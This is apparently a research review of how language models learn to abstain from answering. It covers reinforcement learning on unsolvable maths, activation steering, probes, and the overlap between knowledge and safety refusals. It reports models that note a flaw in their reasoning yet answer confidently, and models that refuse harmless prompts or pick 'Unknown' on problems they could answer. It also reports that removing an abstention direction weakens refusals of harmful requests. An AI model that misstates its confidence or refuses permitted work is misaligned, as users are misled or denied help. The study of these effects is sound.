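Much of this work responds to a weakness in reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. Kirichenko and colleagues measured it with AbstentionBench, which combines 20 datasets and has over 35,000 unanswerable questions. On questions that called for abstention, two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they were built from. The drop appeared even in maths and science, the main focus of reasoning training.

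They also tested an open model, Tülu 3, after each stage of its training. Supervised tuning and training on human preferences mostly raised abstention, and a final stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers lowered it again. Letting a reasoning model reason for longer raised its accuracy but left abstention unchanged or reduced it. The model often expressed doubt about a question in its written reasoning, then gave a definite answer anyway. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, but the likely cause would apply to any model rewarded only for right answers, since any guess is then worth trying.

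### Mixing unsolvable problems into maths training

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) saw the same effect when they trained models on competition maths. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% of a set of faulty word problems before training and 8% afterwards. To counter this, they replaced a tenth of the training problems with unsolvable ones.

The researchers made the unsolvable problems by having OpenAI's o3-mini edit existing ones. It could delete a key fact, make one vague, add an impossible condition, ask about something not in the problem, or delete the question itself. In a problem about finding an average, one edit changed the set of whole numbers from 1 to 2015 into "some positive integers", so the average could no longer be determined. Two of the researchers checked a sample and judged 87% of the edits in it successful, so some of the supposedly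 unsolvable training problems probably had answers.

The model received a reward of 1 for correctly answering a solvable problem or saying "I don't know" to an unsolvable one, and 0 otherwise. Every question came with an instruction to say "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. The table compares ordinary reinforcement learning with the version that included unsolvable problems. SelfAware is the set of factual questions without definite answers that Zhang and colleagues used to test R-Tuning.

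| Model | SelfAware, declined | Unsolvable maths, declined | GSM8K, right | 2023 AMC contest, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 94% | 1% → 73% | 90% → 88% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 9% → 99% | 2% → 90% | 90% → 85% | 57% → 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1% → 70% | 0% → 75% | 83% → 79% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 16% → 35% | 0% → 1% | 80% → 80% | 57% → 47% |

The SelfAware result doesn't establish Shi and colleagues' conclusion that the models learned to recognize the limits of their own knowledge. Shi and colleagues, like Zhang and colleagues, tested only the unanswerable questions, so the result can't rule out that the models declined questions indiscriminately. Those questions are also easy to recognize as unanswerable. One asks where all aliens are located, and others concern matters of taste, philosophy or the future. According to *Abstain-R1*, an untrained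 model with 3 billion parameters declined 82% of them when the prompt invited it to. Training on unsolvable maths problems may therefore have mostly restored a willingness to abstain that ordinary maths training had suppressed.

The smallest model's results are also evidence against the idea that a skill transferred. The model declined 19 percentage points more of the SelfAware questions but almost none of the unsolvable maths problems, so it can't have learned to spot flaws in maths problems and then applied that ability to SelfAware.

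Within maths, the larger models learned to tell solvable problems from unsolvable ones. When half the training problems were unsolvable, a model that couldn't tell them apart would have received the most reward by declining everything. Qwen2.5-7B declined about 95% of the unanswerable test questions, yet its average accuracy on solvable maths fell only from about 55% to 45%.

The reward may also have taught the models to decline some problems because they were too hard. With one problem in ten unsolvable, a model that can't tell whether a problem is sound gets an average reward of 0.1 by declining. By answering, it gets 0.9 times its chance of solving a sound problem, which is less than 0.1 if that chance is below one in nine. Declining very hard problems would then bring a higher average reward, whether or not they contain a flaw. This could explain some of the loss on the AMC contest, but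 the paper doesn't report how many solvable problems the models declined.

### Ten updates on a payphone problem

Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, trained reasoning models on a single problem. It says that the price of a payphone call drops to $0.20 a minute after 16 minutes, and asks for the cost of a 36-minute call. It never gives the price of the first 16 minutes. Each training step works as follows:

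1. The model writes 32 responses to the problem, with no instruction about abstaining.
2. A frozen copy of the original model processes the same responses, with an added instruction to answer if the given information is enough and to abstain if it isn't.
3. At each point in each response, the training program compares the two models' probabilities for the next token.
4. An update moves the first model's probabilities towards those of the copy.

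The program measures the gap between the two by adding up *p* ln(*p*/*q*) over all possible next tokens, where *p* is the probability from the model in training and *q* is the probability from the copy. Suppose the model in training gives 90% to a word that begins a guess and 10% to one that begins an abstention, while the copy gives 40% and 60%. The gap is then 0.9 ln(0.9/0.4) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.6), or about 0.55. If the two agree, the gap is zero and there is nothing to correct. The model learns from the difference that the instruction makes, so nobody has to label the problem as unanswerable.

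After ten steps, Li and Gu tested the model without the instruction on 404 unanswerable and 340 answerable questions. The table gives results for Qwen3-4B.

| Version | Unanswerable, declined | Answerable, right | Answerable, declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 47.0% | 90.6% | 0.0% |
| Original model with the instruction | 74.8% | 90.3% | 0.6% |
| Trained on 1,120 mixed problems | 76.7% | 90.0% | 0.9% |
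| Trained on the payphone problem | 86.1% | 87.1% | 3.2% |
| Trained on the payphone problem with the price restored | 45.8% | 90.3% | 0.0% |
| Trained on five prompts without numbers (average of five models) | 76.7% | 85.5% | 5.4% |

Restoring the missing price removed the whole gain, which is good evidence that the gain came from the missing information and not from the subject of phone calls. The prompts without numbers also support this conclusion. In one, an unspecified policy applies to an unnamed case, and the question is what the policy requires.

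Li and Gu also group an ordinary solvable problem about picking apples with the controls that failed, although training on it raised abstention on unanswerable questions to 60.9%. Two supposedly unanswerable problems had almost no effect on abstention. One of them asks for the largest angle of a triangle whose angles are in the ratio 1:2:3. That problem has an answer, 90 degrees, so its failure to teach abstention fits their account.

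The gains varied with model size. Qwen3-8B rose from 47.8% to 85.9%, about as much as Qwen3-4B. Qwen3-1.7B rose only from 53.5% to 64.1%, less than it gained from the instruction alone.

Abstention also rose on history questions, and on graduate science questions from GPQA it nearly tripled, to 72.5%. These subjects are far from the training problems, but the reason to abstain was still that the question couldn't be answered. Kirichenko and colleagues had made the GPQA questions unanswerable by deleting everything before the final question. One reads only "What is its oscillation frequency?", followed by four formulas, with no mention of what is oscillating. An expert physicist couldn't answer it either, so we can't tell from an abstention whether the model can recognize the limits of its own knowledge of physics.

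The answerable GPQA questions are more informative about missing knowledge. Li and Gu report that longer training made the models decline more of the hard ones, where "genuine knowledge gaps resemble missing premises". They count these as false abstentions because the questions have answers, but the paper's totals imply that the trained model got only 18 of the 40 right, so some of those declines may have been warranted. Across the whole test, the model declined 11 answerable questions and gave 12 fewer right answers than before, which suggests that many of the declines replaced right answers. Li and Gu don't say how many of the 11 came from GPQA. If most did, the false abstention rate on GPQA would be far above 3.2%.

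### Noticing the gap and answering anyway

Training on one problem could change so much because the model could already detect most of the gaps. Li and Gu had another model read only the written reasoning and judge whether it identified a missing premise or similar flaw. Before training, the reasoning identified a flaw in 316 of the 404 unanswerable questions, but the model still gave an unsupported answer to 135 of those. After training, the reasoning identified a flaw in 356, and the model gave an unsupported answer to 16 of those. Most of the improvement came from the model giving fewer unsupported answers after identifying a flaw, though it also identified flaws in 40 more questions.

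Li and Gu fitted simple classifiers to the original model's activations to separate solvable questions from unanswerable ones. The classifiers had an average AUROC of 0.957 on the original model and 0.955 on the trained model, without refitting. Training barely changed this internal signal, even though it greatly changed the model's final answers.

Liu, Liu and colleagues, in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, found the same mismatch in five other reasoning models. The models correctly declined between 18% and 52% of a sample of Shi and colleagues' unsolvable maths problems. When they failed, they either invented the missing information or kept reasoning until they reached the length limit. When Liu and colleagues interrupted the reasoning in these failed cases and asked why the problem was unanswerable, the models could explain correctly in 81–99% of them. These figures overstate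 what the models had noticed for themselves, because the question revealed that the problem was unanswerable. When asked only for an answer at the same points, the models could correctly abstain in 19–47% of the cases that had ended in an invented answer.

Li and Gu also compared the directions in which different examples would push the model's parameters, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Compared with a batch of new unanswerable maths problems, the payphone problem scored 0.81 and its solvable counterpart scored 0.52. The payphone update was almost unrelated to one that would improve solutions to solvable problems (0.05), which fits the small effect on ordinary maths. It was also almost unrelated to one that would increase refusals of harmful requests (−0.03). The comparison doesn't show how the payphone update relates to missing facts, because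 it didn't include questions whose answers the model lacked.

### Results by subject

*Abstain-R1* gives a fuller breakdown by subject. Its method first uses supervised learning to tune Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 4,600 examples from many subjects, then applies reinforcement learning on Shi and colleagues' maths problems, about 30% of which are unsolvable. On an unsolvable problem, the model earns 0.3 points for abstaining and another 0.7 if it correctly explains what is wrong. It loses a point for abstaining on a solvable one.

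The table shows the original model's results and then the trained model's.

| Subject | Unanswerable, declined | Answerable, declined | Answerable, right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 6.4% → 68.6% | 4.5% → 0.4% | 46.6% → 71.2% |
| Biology | 20.0% → 82.0% | 34.0% → 25.0% | 55.0% → 67.0% |
| Social bias | 10.0% → 98.0% | 34.0% → 21.0% | 64.0% → 78.0% |
| Reading comprehension | 2.5% → 76.0% | 23.5% → 29.0% | 52.5% → 54.0% |
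| Medicine | 0.0% → 53.0% | 5.0% → 11.0% | 39.0% → 43.0% |
| Fact-checking | 12.0% → 73.0% | 47.0% → 50.0% | 28.0% → 24.5% |
| Ethics | 8.0% → 31.0% | 0.0% → 8.0% | 95.0% → 87.0% |
| World knowledge | 20.5% → 58.5% | 21.5% → 39.0% | 42.5% → 37.0% |

The model abstained on more unanswerable questions in every subject, but the effect on answerable questions varied. In maths, it declined fewer solvable problems and solved many more. In world knowledge, the share of answerable questions it declined rose by 17.5 points, the largest rise in any subject, but the share it answered correctly fell by only 5.5 points. Its accuracy on the questions it did answer rose from 54% to 61%, so many of the added abstentions probably replaced wrong answers.

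The supervised stage included every subject in the table, so these results don't isolate the effect of the maths training. Another version skipped that stage and was trained with reinforcement learning on maths alone. Over the whole test, the share of unanswerable questions it declined rose from 9.4% to 65.1%, and false abstention fell from 18.8% to 12.5%. About a third of the test is maths, so even declining every unanswerable maths problem would have raised the total to only about 40% without more abstention in other subjects. Abstention learned on maths must therefore have spread. But only 13% of this version's abstentions came with a correct explanation of what was wrong with the question. The model may have declined many questions without finding the flaw, or found it without having learned to explain it.

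A further test, using multiple-choice questions, comes closer to measuring how the model handles missing knowledge. One part covers Carnatic music, a classical tradition of southern India that a small model knows little about. The fully trained model declined 38.9% of the answerable questions in this part, up from 35.4%, and answered about 41% wrongly, down from about 45%. On PopQA, it declined 60.6% of the unanswerable questions, up from 35.8%, and lost almost no right answers. So the training helped a good deal with questions labelled unanswerable, but hardly at all with answerable questions that the model couldn't answer.

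### Confidence learned on maths

Training a model to judge its own answers addresses missing knowledge more directly than training it to find flaws in questions. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct this way, using only maths problems, in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*. They first put a confidence threshold in the prompt and rewarded the model for following it, but the model's abstention rate barely changed with the threshold, much as Moon found with other small models.

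They then had the model state a confidence *p* with every answer and let the user set the threshold. The reward averages the results over all thresholds from 0 to 1, which gives 2*p* − *p*² for a right answer and −*p*² for a wrong one. The expected reward is highest when the model states its true chance of being right. This is the Brier-1 reward, which kept Tan and colleagues' models from giving up on hard maths.

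Wu and colleagues tested the model on BeyondAIME, a set of very hard maths problems, and on SimpleQA, which has short questions about obscure facts. In the last row, the model is assumed to abstain when its confidence is below 50%, and right answers and withheld wrong answers both count as correct decisions.

| Measure | BeyondAIME, before | After | SimpleQA, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
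| Right if it always answers | 29.1% | 39.5% | 6.2% | 5.8% |
| Ranking (AUROC) | 0.715 | 0.902 | 0.561 | 0.704 |
| Calibration error | 0.632 | 0.177 | 0.821 | 0.459 |
| Correct decisions | 33.8% | 78.2% | 14.2% | 54.0% |

SimpleQA questions are complete and have answers, so the model couldn't have improved by detecting flaws in them. Its ranking still improved from slightly better than chance to moderately good, without any training on facts. This is the clearest evidence that something learned on maths helps a model predict which questions it can answer correctly.

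The decision threshold transferred much less well. On SimpleQA, the model got 54.0% of its decisions right, whereas declining every question would have got 94.2% right. For at least 40% of the questions, it gave a wrong answer with a stated confidence of at least 50%. Wu and colleagues emphasise that its calibration error was close to that of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger model, but both errors were large. A model that stated 6% confidence every time would have been almost perfectly calibrated, though its confidence would have been useless for ranking answers by how likely they were to be correct.

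Kadavath and colleagues, who trained models on trivia and tested them on other tasks, also found that ranking transferred better than calibration. Their models were mostly underconfident on the new tasks, whereas the maths-trained model was overconfident on facts. In both cases, the success rate on the training tasks was a poor guide to the success rate on the new ones. Wu and colleagues call calibration a transferable "meta-skill", and the ranking result supports a limited version of that claim. But the improvement in ranking may not depend on rewarding stated confidence. Wu and colleagues also tested a model rewarded only for right answers on maths, and took its confidence from the critic, a second network that learns during training to predict whether the model will succeed. On SimpleQA, the critic's confidence ranked answers slightly better than the stated confidence did, with an AUROC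 of 0.734, but its calibration error was larger, at 0.665.

### A missing premise and a missing fact

The prompt shows whether a question is flawed but not whether the model remembers the answer, so one kind of abstention could easily improve without the other.

Two questions from Zhang and colleagues' case studies, and a third made by removing the name from the second, illustrate a proper test. Training on unsolvable maths could teach a model either to check questions for gaps, to judge both questions and its own knowledge, or to be more cautious in general.

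| Question | Checks for gaps | Judges both | More cautious in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is Lion Air headquartered? (the model knows) | Answers | Answers | May decline |
| What field does Lee Alvin DuBridge work in? (the model doesn't know) | Gives a wrong answer | Declines | May decline |
| What field does he work in? (no name given) | Declines | Declines | Declines |

SelfAware and the shortened GPQA questions test only abilities like the one in the last row, where all three accounts predict the same result, so high scores there can't show that a model can identify the facts it lacks. The model declined few of Li and Gu's answerable questions, which helps to rule out general caution. Few tests cover abilities like the one in the second row. Ranking improved on SimpleQA after training in which the model judged its own answers. After training on flawed questions, the model gave nearly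 as many wrong answers about Carnatic music as before.

The two kinds of abstention may still share part of a skill, because both require the model to act on a warning sign instead of producing a plausible answer. Li and Gu's internal results suggest that training mostly changed how the model acts on the sign. If the model acts in the same way on a sign that it doesn't remember a fact, then practising on maths could help with facts. It would help only where the model already has a usable warning sign, and Li and Gu acknowledge that their method wouldn't work on subtle factual errors that neither the activations nor the prompted copy detects.

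Their instruction to the model is to abstain if a question is unanswerable "from the given information". Taken literally, that covers almost every closed-book question, including the one about Lion Air, because the prompt doesn't contain the answer. The trained model evidently didn't apply it that literally to the test's answerable questions, but 261 of those 340 were maths problems, which usually supply the facts they depend on. A test on ordinary trivia, with separate scores for questions the model knows the answer to and those it doesn't, would show whether the training makes it abstain on trivia it could answer.

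## What is shared inside the model

A model that learns to say "I don't know" on trivia could start saying it on maths or poems for two reasons. It might use one internal judgment of whether it can answer, whatever the task, in which case useful abstention would spread. Or it might judge each task separately but produce every "I don't know" in the same way, so training that makes the reply more likely on trivia would make it more likely everywhere, which would mostly make the model more cautious. Researchers look for evidence of both in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt.

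### Directions in activation space

At each layer of a language model, every token has an activation, a list of numbers that the next layer takes as input. In Qwen3-4B the list has 2,560 numbers, so each activation is a point in a 2,560-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a fixed pattern of changes, such as raising one number, lowering another and leaving a third unchanged.

To find a direction for abstention, researchers run the model on questions that call for abstention and on similar questions that don't, then subtract the average activation for the second group from the average for the first. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) uses pairs of questions that differ only in the detail that calls for abstention. In one pair, the first question is who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* and the second is who wrote *Starlight Reverie*, an invented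 novel. In another, the first question is when the 2006 film *Casino Royale* came out, and the second omits the year, so it is unclear which film the user means. If the average activation were (3, 1, 5) for questions about invented novels and (1, 1, 4) for questions about real ones, the direction would be (2, 0, 1).

Researchers can then add the direction to the activations as the model runs, which they call steering. If a new question produced the activation (1, 2, 4), adding the direction would make it (3, 2, 5), and the later layers would continue from those numbers. Steering doesn't change the model's parameters. Since any large change to the activations can disrupt the model's output, a good experiment includes a separate run with a random direction of the same length for comparison.

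The subtraction picks up every difference between the two groups of questions, including topic and style. Itai and colleagues found that directions from their matched pairs changed abstention more than directions from unrelated datasets did. They also found that a direction taken from one kind of question changed abstention on other kinds, which suggests the directions have something in common.

### One direction for several kinds of question

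Lim and colleagues extracted one direction each from questions whose passage lacks the answer (SQuAD 2), unsolvable maths problems (UMWP) and questions with false premises (FalseQA). The similarities between the three directions ranged from 0.24 to 0.57, where 1 means the same direction. To isolate what the three share, they used singular value decomposition to find the single direction that best fits them all. This direction accounted for 55–67% of their combined squared length, compared with 33% if the three had been unrelated.

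They added this shared direction while three models responded to answerable questions that each normally answered. The table gives the percentage of responses in which the model abstained, first with the shared direction and then with a random one. They did not use TriviaQA or the small talk to find the shared direction.

| Model | SQuAD 2 | UMWP | FalseQA | TriviaQA | Small talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
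| Llama 3.1 8B | 100 / 3 | 100 / 2 | 94 / 4 | 88 / 6 | 90 / 10 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 78 / 1 | 95 / 7 | 92 / 4 | 91 / 13 | 64 / 4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 100 / 12 | 92 / 10 | 96 / 6 | 93 / 1 | 86 / 4 |

The shared direction produced abstention on 78–100% of the questions in the three original sets and on 88–93% of TriviaQA questions. The random direction never produced abstention on more than 13%. This is strong evidence that one change to the activations can make a model abstain on passages, maths and trivia.

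Steering does not show that the model uses one judgment of what it knows. The questions had answers, and the added direction was the same whether or not the model knew them. When asked who had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony, the steered Gemma called it a trick question and wrongly claimed that neither man had any children. Adding the direction shows only that different tasks share a way of producing abstention. The model may still detect different things in each task before it abstains.

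The model's replies to small talk support this reading. When someone wrote "Hey man, what's up?", Llama normally replied that it was just there to help. Under steering, it said there was no earlier conversation or context. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that the direction may reflect a general tendency to withhold responses, and that their results don't show whether the abstentions were warranted. A more informative test would steer the model weakly and check whether it starts declining the questions it would get wrong before the ones it would get right.

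Llama and Qwen also abstained in different ways. On the first three sets, Llama withheld an answer altogether in 97% of its responses, but Qwen did so in 28%. Another 60% of Qwen's responses both abstained and gave an answer, nearly always by rejecting the question's premise.

Subtracting the direction reduced abstention instead. Across five models, abstention fell to between 7% and 22% on unanswerable questions that the models had previously declined. Subtracting a random direction also reduced it, to between 58% and 82%, so some of those abstentions were easy to disturb. Subtracting the abstention direction also made the models more likely to comply with harmful requests, so an edit meant to change abstention can weaken safety behaviour.

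### What steering does to the reply

In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) pushed Qwen3-1.7B's activations towards abstention once, just before the first word of the reply. When the push was about nine tenths of the activation's length, 97% of the replies to questions the model had got wrong began with words typical of its abstentions, such as "As of". Only 30% were abstentions, and the rest went on to give an answer.

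When steering was twice as strong, every reply to a question the model had answered correctly began with those words, but 53% of these replies still gave the right answer. Forcing the reply to start with the same words, without changing any activations, produced about as many abstentions as steering did. The direction therefore seems to control how the reply begins, while the words that follow depend partly on whether the model has the fact. Lim and colleagues may have obtained fuller abstentions because they added their direction at every token instead of once.

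Pushing the other way left 93% of the model's right answers intact. It also made the model attempt questions it had declined, but 77% of those replies were wrong, so suppressing abstention did not uncover hidden knowledge. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports a related result from steering three models towards "unknown" on PopQA questions they had got wrong but could answer correctly on another try. Steering corrected 11%, 3% and 3% of these answers, compared with 6%, 6% and 9% for a random direction. Each percentage is based on only 33 to 71 questions.

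Steering can also exaggerate how much a model normally relies on a direction. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, studied a feature in Gemma 2 2B that is more active when a question names an unfamiliar person, film, city or song. Earlier researchers had made the model abstain on almost all questions about unknown entities by adding a vector in this feature's direction, about twice as long as the usual activation. Che and Li instead copied the feature's ordinary value from a question about an unknown entity into a matching question about a known one. This reproduced only a small fraction of the normal difference in abstention between the two questions.

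They also tested directions made by subtracting one average from another. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying in the value for an unknown entity had a strong effect, but removing it from a question about an unknown entity had a weak one. The direction could produce abstention, but the model could also abstain without it. The results in Gemma were roughly the reverse. Lim and colleagues pushed activations by 65% of their typical length in Llama and Qwen, and didn't compare this with the differences that ordinary questions produce. Their shared direction can cause abstention on many tasks, but it may not be the usual cause.

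### Reading the judgment instead of forcing the reply

Testing whether the judgment itself is shared requires a different experiment. Kazei trained probes, which are simple classifiers applied to a model's activations, to predict whether an answer would be right before the model wrote its first word. He trained each probe on one of three sets of factual questions and applied it unchanged to the other two. The sets were PopQA, TriviaQA and a new collection called ConfabQA, which includes questions about obscure facts and about events after the models' training.

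He scored each probe by how far its accuracy exceeded that of always predicting the more common outcome. In Llama 3.2 3B, the average margin was 18.9 percentage points on the set used for training and 15.2 on the others, so the probes kept about 81% of their margin. In Gemma 2 2B, the probes worked within each set but did worse than a constant guess on the others, where their margin was −54% of the original. The figure for Qwen3-1.7B was −14%, although its probes had only a small margin on the training set.

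In Llama, then, something that predicts right answers carries over between sets of factual questions. Model size doesn't seem to explain the difference between Llama and Qwen. On PopQA, Llama's activations improved predictions by 24.9 points over the best classifier that used only features of the questions, compared with 4.4 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 5.8 for the larger Qwen3-4B. Kazei had grouped abstentions with wrong answers, but the Llama probe wasn't just detecting upcoming abstentions, because the improvement was still 20.8 points when he removed them.

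Kazei suggests that post-training caused the difference between the models. Meta trained Llama 3 to decline questions that it had answered confidently and wrongly, and the published accounts of Qwen3 and Gemma describe no similar stage. If he is right, abstention training may help create a transferable signal as well as change how a model acts on one. But the models differ in many other ways, and nobody has tested this by training one of them with and without that stage.

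Kazei measured accuracy at a fixed cut-off, so the collapse in Gemma could come from a misplaced threshold even if the model still ranked new questions well. The Llama result is also limited, because all three sets contain short factual questions. *Dr. No* (2026) looked at a wider change. It studied abstention in models that accept images, and found that its signal transferred unevenly between different reasons a question couldn't be answered.

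### Training on knowledge and on safety

If different kinds of declining share a route to the output, training one kind should affect the others. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, trained three models on two kinds of refusal. For missing knowledge, they used CRaFT, Zhu and colleagues' form of refusal-aware tuning. For safety, they used FalseReject, a dataset meant to teach models to decline harmful requests but not harmless ones that look similar. They tried each kind of training alone and one after the other, in both orders.

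The table gives percentages for Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, in that order. The harmless prompts come from XSTest, a test for needless refusals.

| Training | GSM8K, right | TriviaQA, declined | Harmless prompts, declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66 / 63 / 48 | 17 / 25 / 12 | 26 / 35 / 83 |
| Knowledge only | 42 / 37 / 45 | 40 / 45 / 37 | 60 / 55 / 69 |
| Safety only | 50 / 71 / 51 | 32 / 40 / 42 | 12 / 20 / 80 |
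| Knowledge, then safety | 67 / 70 / 52 | 30 / 44 / 24 | 15 / 18 / 32 |
| Safety, then knowledge | 35 / 60 / 45 | 50 / 44 / 45 | 75 / 66 / 84 |

Safety training alone made all three models decline more trivia questions, although trivia isn't dangerous. In Llama, the extra declines barely reduced wrong answers, which fell from 19.8% to 19.2%, while right answers fell from 63.1% to 48.5%. Gemma also lost far more right answers than wrong ones, but Qwen lost more wrong answers than right ones. Knowledge training spread to safety behavior in two of the three models, and it more than doubled the share of harmless prompts that Llama declined.

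Models declined 15–32% of harmless prompts when safety training came last, but 66–84% when knowledge training came last. Son and colleagues suggest that safety training suppresses answers broadly before knowledge training can make the declines more selective.

Part of the explanation may simply be that the last stage matters most, and only FalseReject was designed to discourage needless refusals. The earlier stage must matter too, because models given safety and then knowledge training declined harmless prompts 11 to 16 points more often than those given knowledge training alone. The maths scores are less consistent. Adding safety training before knowledge training lowered Llama's score, raised Qwen's and left Gemma's unchanged. Son and colleagues don't report how many maths problems the models declined, so some of the losses could come from shorter working rather than from more abstention.

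Son and colleagues' analysis of activations fits the spread of abstention from safety to trivia. They wrote 213 sets of matched prompts, each containing one request the model should decline because it lacks the knowledge, one it should decline for safety, and an acceptable version of each. At the layer where they matched best, the directions for the two kinds of declining had a similarity of 0.70 to 0.79. A probe trained to separate unsafe requests from acceptable ones was right on 80–86% of the knowledge prompts, but a probe trained on the knowledge prompts was right on only 58–63% of the safety prompts. Guessing would score 50%. The study kept only sets on which every model behaved as intended, so ordinary prompts would probably give messier results.

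### An extra option as a trigger

Abstention can also spread because a new prompt looks like one that called for it. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial models on answerable logic problems that asked whether a conclusion was true or false. When "Unknown" was added as a third option, the models chose it 34.5% of the time, and their average accuracy fell by 19.8 points.

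Replacing "Unknown" with "Triangular" or "Cerulean" changed the abstention rate by at most 6.2 points. One model wrote that it would use "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty". The models had evidently learned to use a spare option for problems they found difficult, whatever its label.

When Ling and colleagues removed the option to abstain and asked the same models about the problems they had declined, about 66% of the answers were right. Guessing between true and false would score 50%. Ling and colleagues conclude that the models could answer these problems, but if the models either knew an answer or guessed, they knew the answers to only about a third of the problems.

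The abstentions were also fairly selective. With the extra option, about 91% of the answers the models gave were right, compared with 79% before. Wrong answers fell from about 21% of all problems to 6%, so losing some right answers would be worthwhile if a wrong answer did more than about 1.35 times as much harm as a right one did good. The models also chose "Unknown" much more often on other problems from the same collections where it was the correct label.

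A classifier that read the model's written reasoning found that in about 41% of the mistaken abstentions, the model had reached the correct conclusion before choosing "Unknown". Li and Gu saw the reverse on the payphone problem before their training, when models identified a flaw and answered anyway. In both cases, the final response did not follow from the reasoning.

Adding the same option to multiple-choice questions in science, medicine and other subjects barely changed accuracy (+0.4 to −4.2 points). One possible reason is that "Unknown" is a standard third answer in this kind of logic problem, meaning that the statements don't settle the matter. Training also contributed. Among the smaller Gemma 4 models, instruction-tuned versions chose "Unknown" more often than versions without that tuning, but the gap mostly closed in the larger models.

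### Tracing abstention to training examples

*From Reweighting to Rewriting* tried to identify which individual fine-tuning examples teach models to abstain, using four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. For each example, the researchers estimated how giving it slightly more weight in training would change the probability of abstaining on 300 questions. These questions called for abstention, mostly because nobody knows the answer or because the premise is false. One example that appeared to encourage abstention was a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, with a response that declined because she is fictional.

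They then retrained each model after deleting or doubling the weight of 2.5% of the data, chosen from the examples with the strongest estimated effects. Both changes had small, inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. So abstention doesn't seem to depend on a few examples that a developer could remove.

Rewriting the responses worked much better. When the researchers kept the prompts but replaced the responses with abstentions, the models abstained on more unanswerable questions. When they used responses that encouraged answering instead, the models abstained on fewer. Even examples that had originally appeared to discourage abstention taught it effectively once their responses were rewritten. Many of these examples had unanswerable prompts that the original responses had answered anyway.

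The choice of prompts also affected how far abstention spread. The targeted rewriting raised abstention most on the two types of question it was aimed at, and much less on matters of opinion and questions with missing context. Rewriting randomly chosen examples produced relatively broader gains, which resembles Kang and colleagues' finding that random "I don't know" labels made a model abstain indiscriminately. Training a model to abstain on prompts that have something in common may therefore help to limit the spread, although the researchers measured it only between kinds of unanswerable question, not to maths or creative writing.
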